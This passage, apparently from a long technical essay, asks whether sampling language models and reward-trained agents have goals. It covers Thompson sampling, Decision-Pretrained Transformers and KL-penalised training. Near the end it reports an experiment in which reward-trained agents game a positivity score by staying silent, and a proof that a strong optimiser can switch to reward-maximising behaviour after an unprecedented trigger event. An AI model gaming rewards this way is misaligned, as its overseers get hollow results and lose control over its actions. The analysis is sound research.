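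Porby therefore adds the requirement that a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. "Negligible" means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. In a language model the prompt acts as the switch, and porby imagines it, purely as an illustration, with 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. The requirement concerns random behaviour, but people write prompts deliberately, and porby considers misuse an extreme concern.

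By this standard the thermometer is trivially goal agnostic, as InertBot is. The forecaster is not, because people care about the world regardless of what they are asked. A chess program that only plays to win isn't either, at least with respect to the board. The language model's apparent preference for winning positions depends on the prompt, and disappears if a user asks for antichess or a recipe. Porby grants that the simulated player has some form of preferences about the board. A system can therefore be goal agnostic and still, under a particular prompt, produce moves for the sake of their effects, which is all that choosing requires under premise 4.

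The standard also depends on how one describes the system. A utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, can fit any behaviour if it includes enough conditions. For example, one could describe DevilBot as simply preferring certain outputs for certain inputs. Porby recognises this and reverses the test, counting a system as goal agnostic only if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences.

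But unconditional descriptions can also be easy to find. A waiter who brings tea to one guest and coffee to another behaves conditionally, yet a single preference that guests get what they order explains both acts. A model tuned to follow instructions might resemble the waiter. Porby counters that broad training leaves little room for a shared preference. A base model continues strong games, weak games, antichess and program logs, and it is hard to think of one outcome that all of these would serve. Porby also suspects that the tuning behind ChatGPT makes some of the helpful character's values independent of the prompt.

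Porby also distinguishes performing Bayesian inference from wanting to perform it. The two could give the same answer to any single question. But a system that wanted to predict well would also act on that goal, for example by giving extra probability to a token that leads into repetitive, easily predicted text. A system that only performs inference would give that token the probability the evidence supports. Porby argues that training on log loss penalises such a bias and does not reward the easier text that follows.

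### What randomness contributes

On Keshet's account, free will does not depend on indeterminism, so the conclusion about language models would be the same without a random draw. With greedy decoding, which Keshet lists among the ordinary ways of producing output, the chess-playing language model writes the same move every time it receives the same prompt under fixed computing conditions. If the random draw were what prevented a language model from choosing, switching to greedy decoding would make it a chooser, which Keshet would not accept.

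Randomness doesn't prevent choice either. In rock-paper-scissors, an observant opponent can beat anyone who plays predictably, so a careful player picks each option a third of the time at random. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Suppose the stakes change so that a win with rock is worth two points and any other win one, with the loser paying what the winner gains. The safe strategy is now to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against that mixture the average gain from each option is:

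- rock: 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 = 0
- paper: 1 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/4 = 0
- scissors: 1 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 0

Suppose a player gives each of three moves a probability of one third because no reply can exploit that mix. The player has chosen the probabilities for their consequences and left the individual move to chance. A die that gives each move a third would produce the same frequencies, so nobody could use them to tell the player from the die. If the stakes change and a different mix becomes better, the player can adjust the probabilities, but the die will still give each move a third.

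Kenton and colleagues' definitions allow for this, since an agent's decision rule may take a random number as one of its inputs, as long as the rule itself adapts.

Premise 3, that drawing a token adds only chance, is therefore also true of the rock-paper-scissors player, so it doesn't help show that a system does not choose. In the refund dispute from Hydari and Iqbal, the network assigned a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order. Whether the network is choosing depends on whether that figure reflects what a support worker would probably do next or what would resolve the dispute, and the decoder's random number doesn't affect which of these it reflects.

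### The shopper and the detective

Premise 2 treats the probabilities as beliefs. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from intentions by "direction of fit", which they explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may end up identical, but Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the men correct a mismatch differently. If eggs are on both lists but not in the basket, the shopper fetches eggs, while the detective crosses them off his list. In Anscombe's terms, a shopper who forgets the eggs makes a mistake of performance, not of judgement.

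*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects direction of fit as an account of what makes a state a belief or a desire. The distinction is still useful for asking what happens when a prediction and a text disagree.

In pretraining, the network is in the detective's position. If it predicts "snow" and the passage continues with "rain", the algorithm changes the weights to fit the passage. In a rollout, there is no independent passage to compare the prediction with. The decoder appends whatever it draws, so the network's output helps to create the text, much as the shopper's list determines what goes into the basket. But a shopper also corrects the basket when it doesn't match the list.

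An experimenter could test for this by editing the text. Suppose that in the diary example the decoder has just drawn "harbour", which makes a sailor the probable author, and the experimenter replaces it with "seedlings". A predictor would treat the new word as evidence and shift towards the gardener, whereas a system with a plan to write about a sailor would try to steer the story back to the sea. The test isn't perfect, because a good predictor would also return to the sea if the likely author would. If the system doesn't return, its sampled prediction is like the shopper's list in that it produces the text, but like the detective's in that a mismatch leads to a change in the prediction, not the text.

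Some philosophers hold that an intention is a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman takes an intention to be an expectation that makes itself come true. The person holds it because they want it to come true, and the expectation represents itself as working in this way. On this view, someone who intends to walk home expects to do so, wants that expectation to come true, and walks home partly because of the expectation.

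Predictions in a rollout are also partly self-fulfilling. Once the decoder has drawn "harbour", the rest of the page will probably read like a sailor's. But self-fulfilment is not enough for an intention. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the example of an insomniac who believes that he will not fall asleep, and realises that this belief is keeping him awake. He doesn't thereby intend to stay awake. Calling the belief an intention would be much more plausible if a desire to stay awake motivated it. Sampling doesn't give a language model what it would need to meet Velleman's definition, which is something like a desire for the text to turn out a certain way and a representation of its own output as what will bring that about.

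Velleman also uses self-fulfilling beliefs to explain the sense of freedom. As Holton notes in *Free Will XV*, a person can correctly affirm either of two incompatible claims when whichever one they affirm will come true. Someone deciding how to travel could truly say either "I will take the train" or "I will take the bus". Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, describes several accounts on which a decision appears free because the evidence available beforehand does not determine it.

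Similarly, a network's rollouts cannot show whether its probabilities were right. Before "harbour", the evidence gave the gardener and the sailor a probability of 0.5 each. A network that gave the sailor 0.9 instead would predict real diaries less well, but it would predict its own rollouts just as accurately, since about nine in ten of them would follow the sailor. A well-trained network gives 0.5 because that fits the diaries people wrote, but a network with a preference between the two stories could give a different figure and its rollouts would still match its predictions.

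Bratman objects that if a general desire for self-knowledge moves people to fulfil their expectations, as Velleman's theory holds, it should also move someone who expects to trip over a step to trip. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, still identify intention with belief, but only with beliefs that rest on practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that intending always involves a belief but that the intention is not even partly that belief.

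If practical reasoning separates choosing from sampling, whether the chess-playing language model chooses a move depends on why it favours that move. Evidence about how a strong player would continue usually supports the same move as reasoning about how to win, so a strong move after a request for one is weak evidence either way. Prediction and reasoning about how to win should give different results when the prompt contains a beginner's game and asks only for its continuation. A predictor should give substantial probability to blunders, whereas a system reasoning about how to win should avoid them.

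## Acting by sampling beliefs about the best action

Thompson sampling is a decision-making method that picks each action with a probability equal to the probability, given current beliefs, that the action is the best one. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933. A program that uses it is a posterior sampler, but it also learns by trial and error which actions get good results and picks them more often. It is therefore a possible counterexample to the claim that if a system samples, it does not choose.

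### One known option and one unknown

Suppose a program picks one of two options in every round. Option A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. Option B pays 1 with an unknown probability p, and the program's prior makes all values of p equally likely. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine. In each round a Thompson sampler takes four steps:

1. It draws a value of p at random from its posterior.
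2. It picks the option that would be best if that value were the true one, which is B if the value is above 0.5 and A otherwise.
3. It observes whether the option paid.
4. It updates its posterior by Bayes' rule.

After three successes of B and no failures, the posterior density of p is 4p³, so

P(p > 0.5) = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375

and the program picks B about 94% of the time. After three failures the density is 4(1 − p)³, the probability that B is better is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the program picks B about 6% of the time. It never has to calculate these figures, because the value it draws is above 0.5 exactly that often.

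The 0.94 is the probability that B is the better option. The probability that B will pay in the next round is 4/5, by Laplace's rule. Both figures come from the same posterior.

A program that always picks the option with the higher expected payout can get stuck on the worse one. Suppose B pays 90% of the time but fails on its first trial. The program's estimate of B's payout falls to 1/3, so it switches to A. Trying A provides no information about B, so the program never goes back, and it earns an average of 0.4 less per round than it would with B. After the same failure, a Thompson sampler still picks B with probability 1/4, so it will soon try B again. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that uncertainty in the posterior leads automatically to exploration.

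The exploration depends on the random draw. If a decoder always took the more probable option, it would pick A after B's first failure and get stuck in the same way. Drawing B leads to a payout or a failure, which is new evidence from outside the program, whereas drawing "harbour" in the diary example provided no information about the diarist.

### The regret guarantee

Researchers usually measure success by regret, the total payout that a program loses by not picking the best option every time. If μ* is the average payout of the best option and μ(aₜ) that of the option picked in round t, then over T rounds

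Regret(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

The regret of a program that picks at random grows in proportion to T. For Thompson sampling with finitely many options, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound that Agrawal and Goyal proved in 2012:

E[Regret(T)] ≤ C × (Σ 1/Δₐ²)² × ln T

Here C is a constant, the sum runs over every option except the best, and Δₐ is the best option's average payout minus option a's. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles ln T, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The bound holds for any fixed set of payout probabilities, whether or not they were drawn from the program's prior.

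*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that such proofs establish low regret in the long run without explaining what Thompson sampling optimises. None of the four steps calculates the value of information. After B's first failure, for example, the program would pick B with probability 1/4 even in the final round, when it can no longer use anything it learns. A planner trying to maximise the total payout would pick A there, since A's expected payout is 0.5 and B's is 1/3. The program therefore doesn't explore in order to learn, although its picks do depend on the payouts it expects.

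### Training a network to predict the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, obtained similar behaviour from a network trained only to predict. For each training example, they generated a random task and a record of actions and rewards, for instance from random play. They labelled the example with the best action, which they could work out because they had created the task. A transformer learned to predict this label from the record, without a description of the task, under log loss.

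The resulting network is called a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. It starts a new task with an empty record. The system then repeatedly samples an action from the network's probabilities and adds the action and its reward to the record. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

The log-loss derivation for text applies here too. The ideal network gives each action the frequency with which it is the label among the tasks that could have produced the record:

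P(label = a | record) = Σ P(task | record) × [a is best in the task]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The sum is the probability that a is the best action, so sampling from the ideal network's predictions is Thompson sampling.

Tasks with several steps need an extra condition. In the general version of Thompson sampling, the program draws a whole task from its posterior and follows the best policy for that task through an entire episode. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. A program that draws the task with the goal on the left walks all the way left, but a network that samples each move separately might wander back and forth. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore lets the network condition on its own earlier moves in the episode, as if someone who knew the task had made them. After one step to the left, the network infers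 that the goal is on the left and keeps going.

The theorem states that, with this change, the network's sequences of states and actions have exactly the same distribution as those of posterior sampling. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, that training covers every relevant situation, and that whoever produced the records knew no more about the task than the records show. If an expert produced them, the expert's frequent use of an action would be evidence that the action is good. The navigation experiments used the simpler version, which omits the network's own moves and which the researchers regard as an approximation.

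The bandit experiments used five options with average payouts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 100,000 training examples. In 200 new tasks of 500 rounds each, the DPT's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard method that favours options whose payout might still turn out to be high, even though nobody had trained the network to explore. The DPT also did well when the payouts were only 0 or 1, which did not occur in its training data.

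In another experiment, the payouts of ten options depended on two features, and the training records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored those features. The DPT had much lower regret than the sampler and did nearly as well as a method that received the features in advance.

The navigation tasks included Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid with an invisible goal. An episode lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for every step spent on the goal. The researchers trained on 80 goal positions and tested on the other 20. Given records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, the DPT scored an average of 61.5. If the record included a visit to the goal, the DPT went straight there. When the researchers scrambled the effects of the movement commands, the DPT inferred the right moves for all 20 unseen scramblings from 100 recorded steps each, and matched the optimal score of 83.

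An earlier method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to predict the next action in the learning history of another program. In Dark Room it did worse than the DPT when given random records. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) analyses both methods as imitation of whatever expert supplies the labels. A network that imitates a poor learning algorithm will not become a good one, however much data it gets. But the network approaches Thompson sampling if the expert knows the best action, even when the records come from poor play.

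Their guarantee for finite data is weak for long runs, because in the worst case the error bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In an experiment with five options paying 0 or 1, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling, although UCB did better. The network had therefore apparently learned something close to Thompson sampling, not just good play in general. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues also found that their networks performed badly with shifted payouts and longer runs, so the robustness that Lee's group reported may depend on the details of training.

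### The decision rule

A general formula covers both imitation and the prediction of best actions. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) define a network as a Bayesian posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the record so far, θ is the unknown fact about the task, and p(θ | D) is the posterior. K is a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action if θ were known. The record can affect the action only through the posterior. If K always picks the best action for θ, the result is Thompson sampling. If K is the behaviour of some observed player in a task with that θ, the result is imitation.

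The two options from the start of this section show how much depends on K. In the table, the posterior for B is the same under every rule, and the customers are invented:

| Decision rule | Probability of picking B after three successes | After three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better option | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Pick the worse option | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Copy customers who know both options and pick the better one 80% of the time | 0.76 | 0.24 |
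| Copy customers who pick B 30% of the time, whatever it pays | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Someone who knew the program's full posterior still could not tell whether it would seek B or avoid it, because that depends on the decision rule. The decision rule can therefore give a goal to a system that only samples from its beliefs.

A language model's posterior predictive distribution has the same form, except that the rule also depends on the text so far. The latent variable is the source of the text, and the rule is to write what that source would write next. Such a predictor adds no goal of its own, but the rule can still carry over the source's goal, as it does with the customers who usually pick the better option.

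The two kinds of rule can also overlap. Lin and colleagues analyze a DPT as an imitator of an expert who has access to the hidden task. The argument's first three premises are therefore true of an ideal DPT: it computes the posterior predictive distribution for the next label, that distribution is a belief about what comes next, and the decoder adds only chance. The system still searches for reward, because its belief about what the expert would do is also a belief about which action works best.

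### Tests on trained networks

Real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. Chen and colleagues tested two conditions that every posterior sampler of their general form must satisfy in certain bandit problems. The first is the martingale property, applied here to action probabilities. The second is that action probabilities depend only on the summary of the record that a Bayesian needs. In a simple bandit with a known amount of noise, that summary is the number of times each option was tried and its total payout, so changing the record without changing these numbers should leave the action probabilities the same.

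The researchers either sorted each record's entries by payout or replaced each option's payouts with others that had the same total. For example, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 might become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They then compared the DPT's average action probabilities before and after the change, over 5,000 new tasks. The DPT failed all 56 tests, with p-values no higher than 0.0003. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the true average difference were zero.

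A DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate the rewards required for a martingale test. The researchers built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records produced by a Thompson sampler. Both variants failed every test with changed records. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. GDPT's regret still closely tracked that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed payouts, so good performance is not enough to show that a network samples from a posterior.

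When the researchers redesigned the DPT and DPT′ to ignore the order of the record, sorting the record no longer had any effect. Both networks still failed when payouts were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause.

Even a small error can produce a tiny p-value when there are many tasks. If a change to the record moved an option's probability by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 5,000 tasks would give a p-value below 10^−40. Many of the altered records were also unlike anything in training. Payouts that rise steadily over 500 rounds practically never occur by chance, and the replacement payouts were spread about twice as widely as real ones. Training on log loss does little to constrain predictions for such records.

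The martingale results for DPT′ are harder to interpret, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ should fail the test. Before any trials in the example with A and B, B is the better option half the time, and in those cases it pays with an average probability of 0.75. A network trained on the rewards of best actions would therefore generate a payout for B with probability 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5. After one trial generated this way, the average probability that B is better would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, even though the generated trial adds no information.

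GDPT avoids this problem because its training records contain ordinary rewards. Its fairest test is the bandit with payouts of 0 or 1, where the Thompson sampler that produced the records used the correct prior. Both exceptions occurred there, and several other p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, but with longer starting records the evidence of a violation was overwhelming. All these networks were small, with four layers and roughly 50,000 weights, while the transformers that came closest to exact posteriors had 2.7 million. Larger networks might come closer here too.

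When we ask whether a network has goals, its regret matters more than how closely it matches posterior sampling. A network that departs from posterior sampling but still has low regret is no less directed at reward than an exact Thompson sampler.

### Whose goal is it?

A defender of the argument can reply that the goal belongs to the designers. Lee's group decided what counted as the best action and labelled every training example accordingly. If they had labelled the worst action instead, the same training would have produced a network that avoids reward. On this view, the designers made the choice, and the network only predicts the label they would have given.

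This is a fair account of where the goal came from. But in a new task the system has no label to copy, and the designers need not know the answer. In the 20 held-out Dark Room tasks, the system had to find the goal by moving around and observing rewards, and it would have ended up in a different place if the goal had been moved. To predict its behaviour, an observer has to know where the reward is. Even an explanation in terms of labels depends on the reward, because the labels were defined by it. A mouse's taste for cheese also has a history outside the mouse, but that is no reason to deny that the mouse is seeking the cheese.

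The comparison with the mouse also suggests a better objection, which uses Kenton and colleagues' check of cutting the link between a decision and its effects. Suppose an experimenter plays a random option in every round, whatever the network outputs, and records the option played. An ideal DPT would still put more and more probability on the best-paying option, even though its output no longer affected anything. In this respect it resembles an adviser who names the best option whether or not anyone follows the advice.

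However, a hand-written Thompson sampler would do the same, because none of its four steps tests whether anyone carries out its picks. The check therefore doesn't distinguish a trained predictor from an ordinary decision-making program. If it shows that the DPT system doesn't choose, it also shows that Thompson sampling doesn't, which would mean that a system can reliably find and exploit the most rewarding action without choosing.

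The DPT's goal is also rigid. The model adapts to which actions bring reward, but not to a change in what the reward numbers are worth. If payouts became losses but the record still listed them as positive numbers, the DPT would keep collecting them, like the thermostat that keeps switching on a cooler in a cold room. To reverse its behaviour, the designers would have to retrain it with different labels or change the sign of the rewards it receives.

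## Conditioning on success and training on reward

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned from labels giving the best action. Chatbot developers seldom have such labels, so after pretraining they use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Under certain conditions, the result is again a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior. So although this training looks more like teaching a system to pursue something than to predict, a reward-trained model may also only sample from its beliefs.

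### Inferring the action from its success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains a construction known as control as inference. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "success", to a model of what an agent might do. An action's probability of success rises exponentially with its reward:

P(success | action) ∝ exp(reward / β)

The number β, a temperature, sets how sharply success depends on reward. To act, the system assumes that it has succeeded, uses Bayes' rule to infer which action it probably took, and samples from the answer:

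P(action | success) ∝ P(action) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a customer-support program offers a refund in 1% of disputes, and a refund earns 5 units more reward than anything else it could do. At β = 1 the refund has a weight of 0.01 × e⁵, or 1.48, and the other actions together have 0.99. The posterior probability of a refund is therefore 1.48 / 2.47, or 0.60. Lower temperatures raise it quickly:

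| β | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 |

As the temperature β approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary reward maximisation. At higher temperatures it keeps picking inferior actions even when the rewards are known exactly, whereas a Thompson sampler would stop picking them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a modified version that handles uncertainty about the environment better and relates it to Thompson sampling.

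### Why a KL penalty produces a posterior

When developers train a language model on reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q is the trained model's distribution over complete responses, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = E_q[reward] − β × KL(q ‖ base)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible q has the same form as the refund calculation:

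posterior(x) = base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z

where x is a response and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

reward(x) = β log posterior(x) − β log base(x) + β log Z

Substituting this into J(q) cancels the base-model terms and leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ posterior)

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals the posterior. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same as approximating the posterior.

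The refund example, at β = 1, shows the trade-off:

| Policy | Expected extra reward | KL from base | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the base model's 1% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Offer a refund 60% of the time | 3.00 | 2.09 | 0.91 |
| Always offer a refund | 5.00 | 4.61 | 0.39 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always offer a refund, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also cite a method that minimises a different divergence and gives comparable results, even though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. From this they conclude that approximating a target distribution explains the success of penalised training better than maximising reward does. But their theory doesn't explain some experimental findings, such as why expected reward grows roughly in proportion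 to the square root of the divergence during training.

Their conclusion is about which mathematical framework suits fine-tuning. It would take a further step to conclude that the trained model has no goals.

### Almost any policy has this form

That further step fails because the formula also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives every response some probability above zero, and define

reward(x) = β × log(π(x) / base(x))

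Putting this reward into the posterior formula returns π. A chess program that plays its strongest move 99.9% of the time and a random legal move otherwise is therefore a Bayesian posterior, with random play as the prior. Porby's DevilBot is also a posterior if a little noise is added. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every language model is also a posterior before the decoder removes any tokens.

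The posterior form alone doesn't determine whether a system has goals. Systems that plainly pursue something have this form, but so does the base model, which is the optimum when the reward is zero everywhere. Telling the cases apart requires knowing where the probabilities come from and whether they would change if the outputs had different effects.

### Whether reward works as evidence

A defender of the argument could reply that the formula uses the word "posterior" too loosely. The word "wind" in the diary was real evidence about its author. But when a support program decides whether to offer a refund, the formula treats success as evidence even though it hasn't happened yet.

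We can test this reply by treating success as real evidence. Suppose an agent can decline a bet, for a reward of 0, or accept it, for a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. The average reward for accepting is −4. Assume the two actions are equally likely beforehand and β = 1. Conditioning on success gives accepting a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or 14.85, and declining a weight of 1, so the agent accepts with probability 0.94.

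Conditioning on success can be a sound way to infer what somebody else did. If a friend comes home from the casino much richer, the friend probably bet and won. But it is a terrible way to decide whether to bet. Levine explains that conditioning on success changes beliefs about luck as well as about actions, so the agent behaves as if it had some control over how the bet turns out.

Levine's remedy is to keep the outcome probabilities fixed and let only the action probabilities change. The weight of accepting is then e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the agent accepts about 2% of the time. This goes beyond plain conditioning because it requires separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't. A decision-maker needs that distinction, unlike someone reading a diary.

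So the reply is right that reward differs from evidence, but this does not support the original argument. When chance affects the outcome, the sensible way to "condition on success" is to select actions by their expected effects.

Conditioning on success and training on reward agree when a model writes a response without interruption, because the decoder appends exactly the token it drew and there is no outside source of randomness. They can differ when a model uses tools or talks to people, because the tools or people supply part of the text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the equivalence proof to an agent's whole trajectory. But the proof compares all possible distributions over trajectories, and an agent that controls only its own actions may be unable to produce the best one.

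Reward also differs from evidence in that developers can set its strength as they like by changing β. Halving β has the same effect as observing success twice, whereas a diary reader who counted one occurrence of the word "wind" twice would be making a mistake.

Reward behaves like evidence in one case, when it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A program can often assign such rewards by checking the answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a base model with five possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the base model's distribution given that the answer is correct.

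Each figure matches the frequency of that answer among the base model's correct answers. A program could produce answers at these rates by repeatedly sampling from the base model, checking each answer, and discarding the wrong ones. It would never rank the correct answers, but it would select outputs because they pass the check, and changing the check would change the outputs.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

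If reward training mostly reweights what the base model already contains, it may be possible to get similar results without a reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by raising the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power and rescaling. This sharpens the distribution, making likely responses much more likely relative to unlikely ones.

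Sampling at a low temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one response begins with A and has probability 0.4, and two begin with B and have probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the decoder raises the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, so it starts with A 16% of the time. The sharpened distribution instead raises the probability of each full response to the fourth power, giving 0.0256 for A and 2 × 0.0081 for B, so it starts with A 61% of the time. It therefore takes into account the responses each opening can lead to, but weighs them only by their probability.

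Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution for real responses, because there are too many possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with MCMC. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version mainly by comparing the base model's probabilities for the two versions. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block. In their setting, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

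They compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, which they trained on mathematics problems. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
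| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen models, sharpened sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. But a low temperature accounts for much of the improvement. The results for Phi are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because training barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

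*Power-SMC* (2026) later introduced a method that was 7 to 40 times faster than the original and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that neither method really samples from the sharpened distribution. In one run of the faster method, the 64 candidate texts had only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which keeps the candidates that are most probable under the base model, reproduced most of the gains.

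Talwar and colleagues also show that the sharpened distribution is the exact optimum of KL-penalised training if the reward is proportional to the base model's log probability. Training models this way brought them much closer to this distribution, but accuracy improved over low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task. So the benefit seems to come from finding responses with high probability under the base model, rather than from sampling the sharpened distribution faithfully.

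More correct samples don't guarantee better final answers either. A common technique is to sample many responses and take the most frequent answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening could lower this technique's accuracy by up to 18.5 percentage points. Suppose a model gives the right answer 55% of the time on each of two problems, so a large vote gets both right. If sharpening changes these figures to 99% and 45%, the average rises to 72%, but the vote now gets one problem wrong.

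The strongest challenge comes from results on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that sharpened sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher on MATH-500 than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. It gave no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised one model, Qwen3-4B, from 10.0% to 19.3% accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

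Zhang and colleagues then combined the base model with its reward-trained version. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. When they instead used the base model's own top choice at those points, with the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

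This supports the view that the base model already has much of the needed ability. It also shows that a few tokens can redirect a whole response, since the responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. A text can therefore consist almost entirely of tokens sampled from a pure predictor and still show most of the effects of reward training.

### Closeness to an imitator

The KL penalty keeps a model close to a predictor of human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this does not ensure the model will rarely do things that people would never do if the predictor is a good Bayesian and the optimiser is strong.

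Suppose that trustworthy people would never take a certain action in some new situation. An imitator that has never encountered the situation is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1/1,000. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of log 1,000 from the imitator, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but an infinite divergence from the people. Because the KL penalty measures only divergence from the imitator, the imitator's uncertainty allows the optimiser to produce a policy that does what the people never would.

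Once an agent has behaved strangely a few times, a good predictor assigns a high probability to more strange behaviour, much as it does to more talk of the sea after "harbour" in the diary. Continuing therefore adds little to the penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor that assigns prior probability to every computable explanation of its data, with more for shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If its program is 20 bits longer, its prior probability is about a million times smaller. Because the two explanations make the same predictions before the event, data from that period can't change their relative weights. Switching to the reward-maximising behaviour after the event therefore adds at most log 2²⁰,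 or about 14 nats, to the total KL divergence from the predictor.

More training data helps only by using up the simple events that could serve as the trigger. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

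The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. With 20 nats, the agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

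An agent that diverges from the base model by 10 nats can always produce a conversation that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this, so the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build. The experiment shows that an optimiser can push a predictor into behaviour that is simple, rewarding and unlike its training data, but it doesn't test whether the best strategies for a powerful agent are simple enough to incur only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation, and asks a person for help when the explanations differ too much. They don't know how to build a practical version.

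### How far current training departs from the ideal

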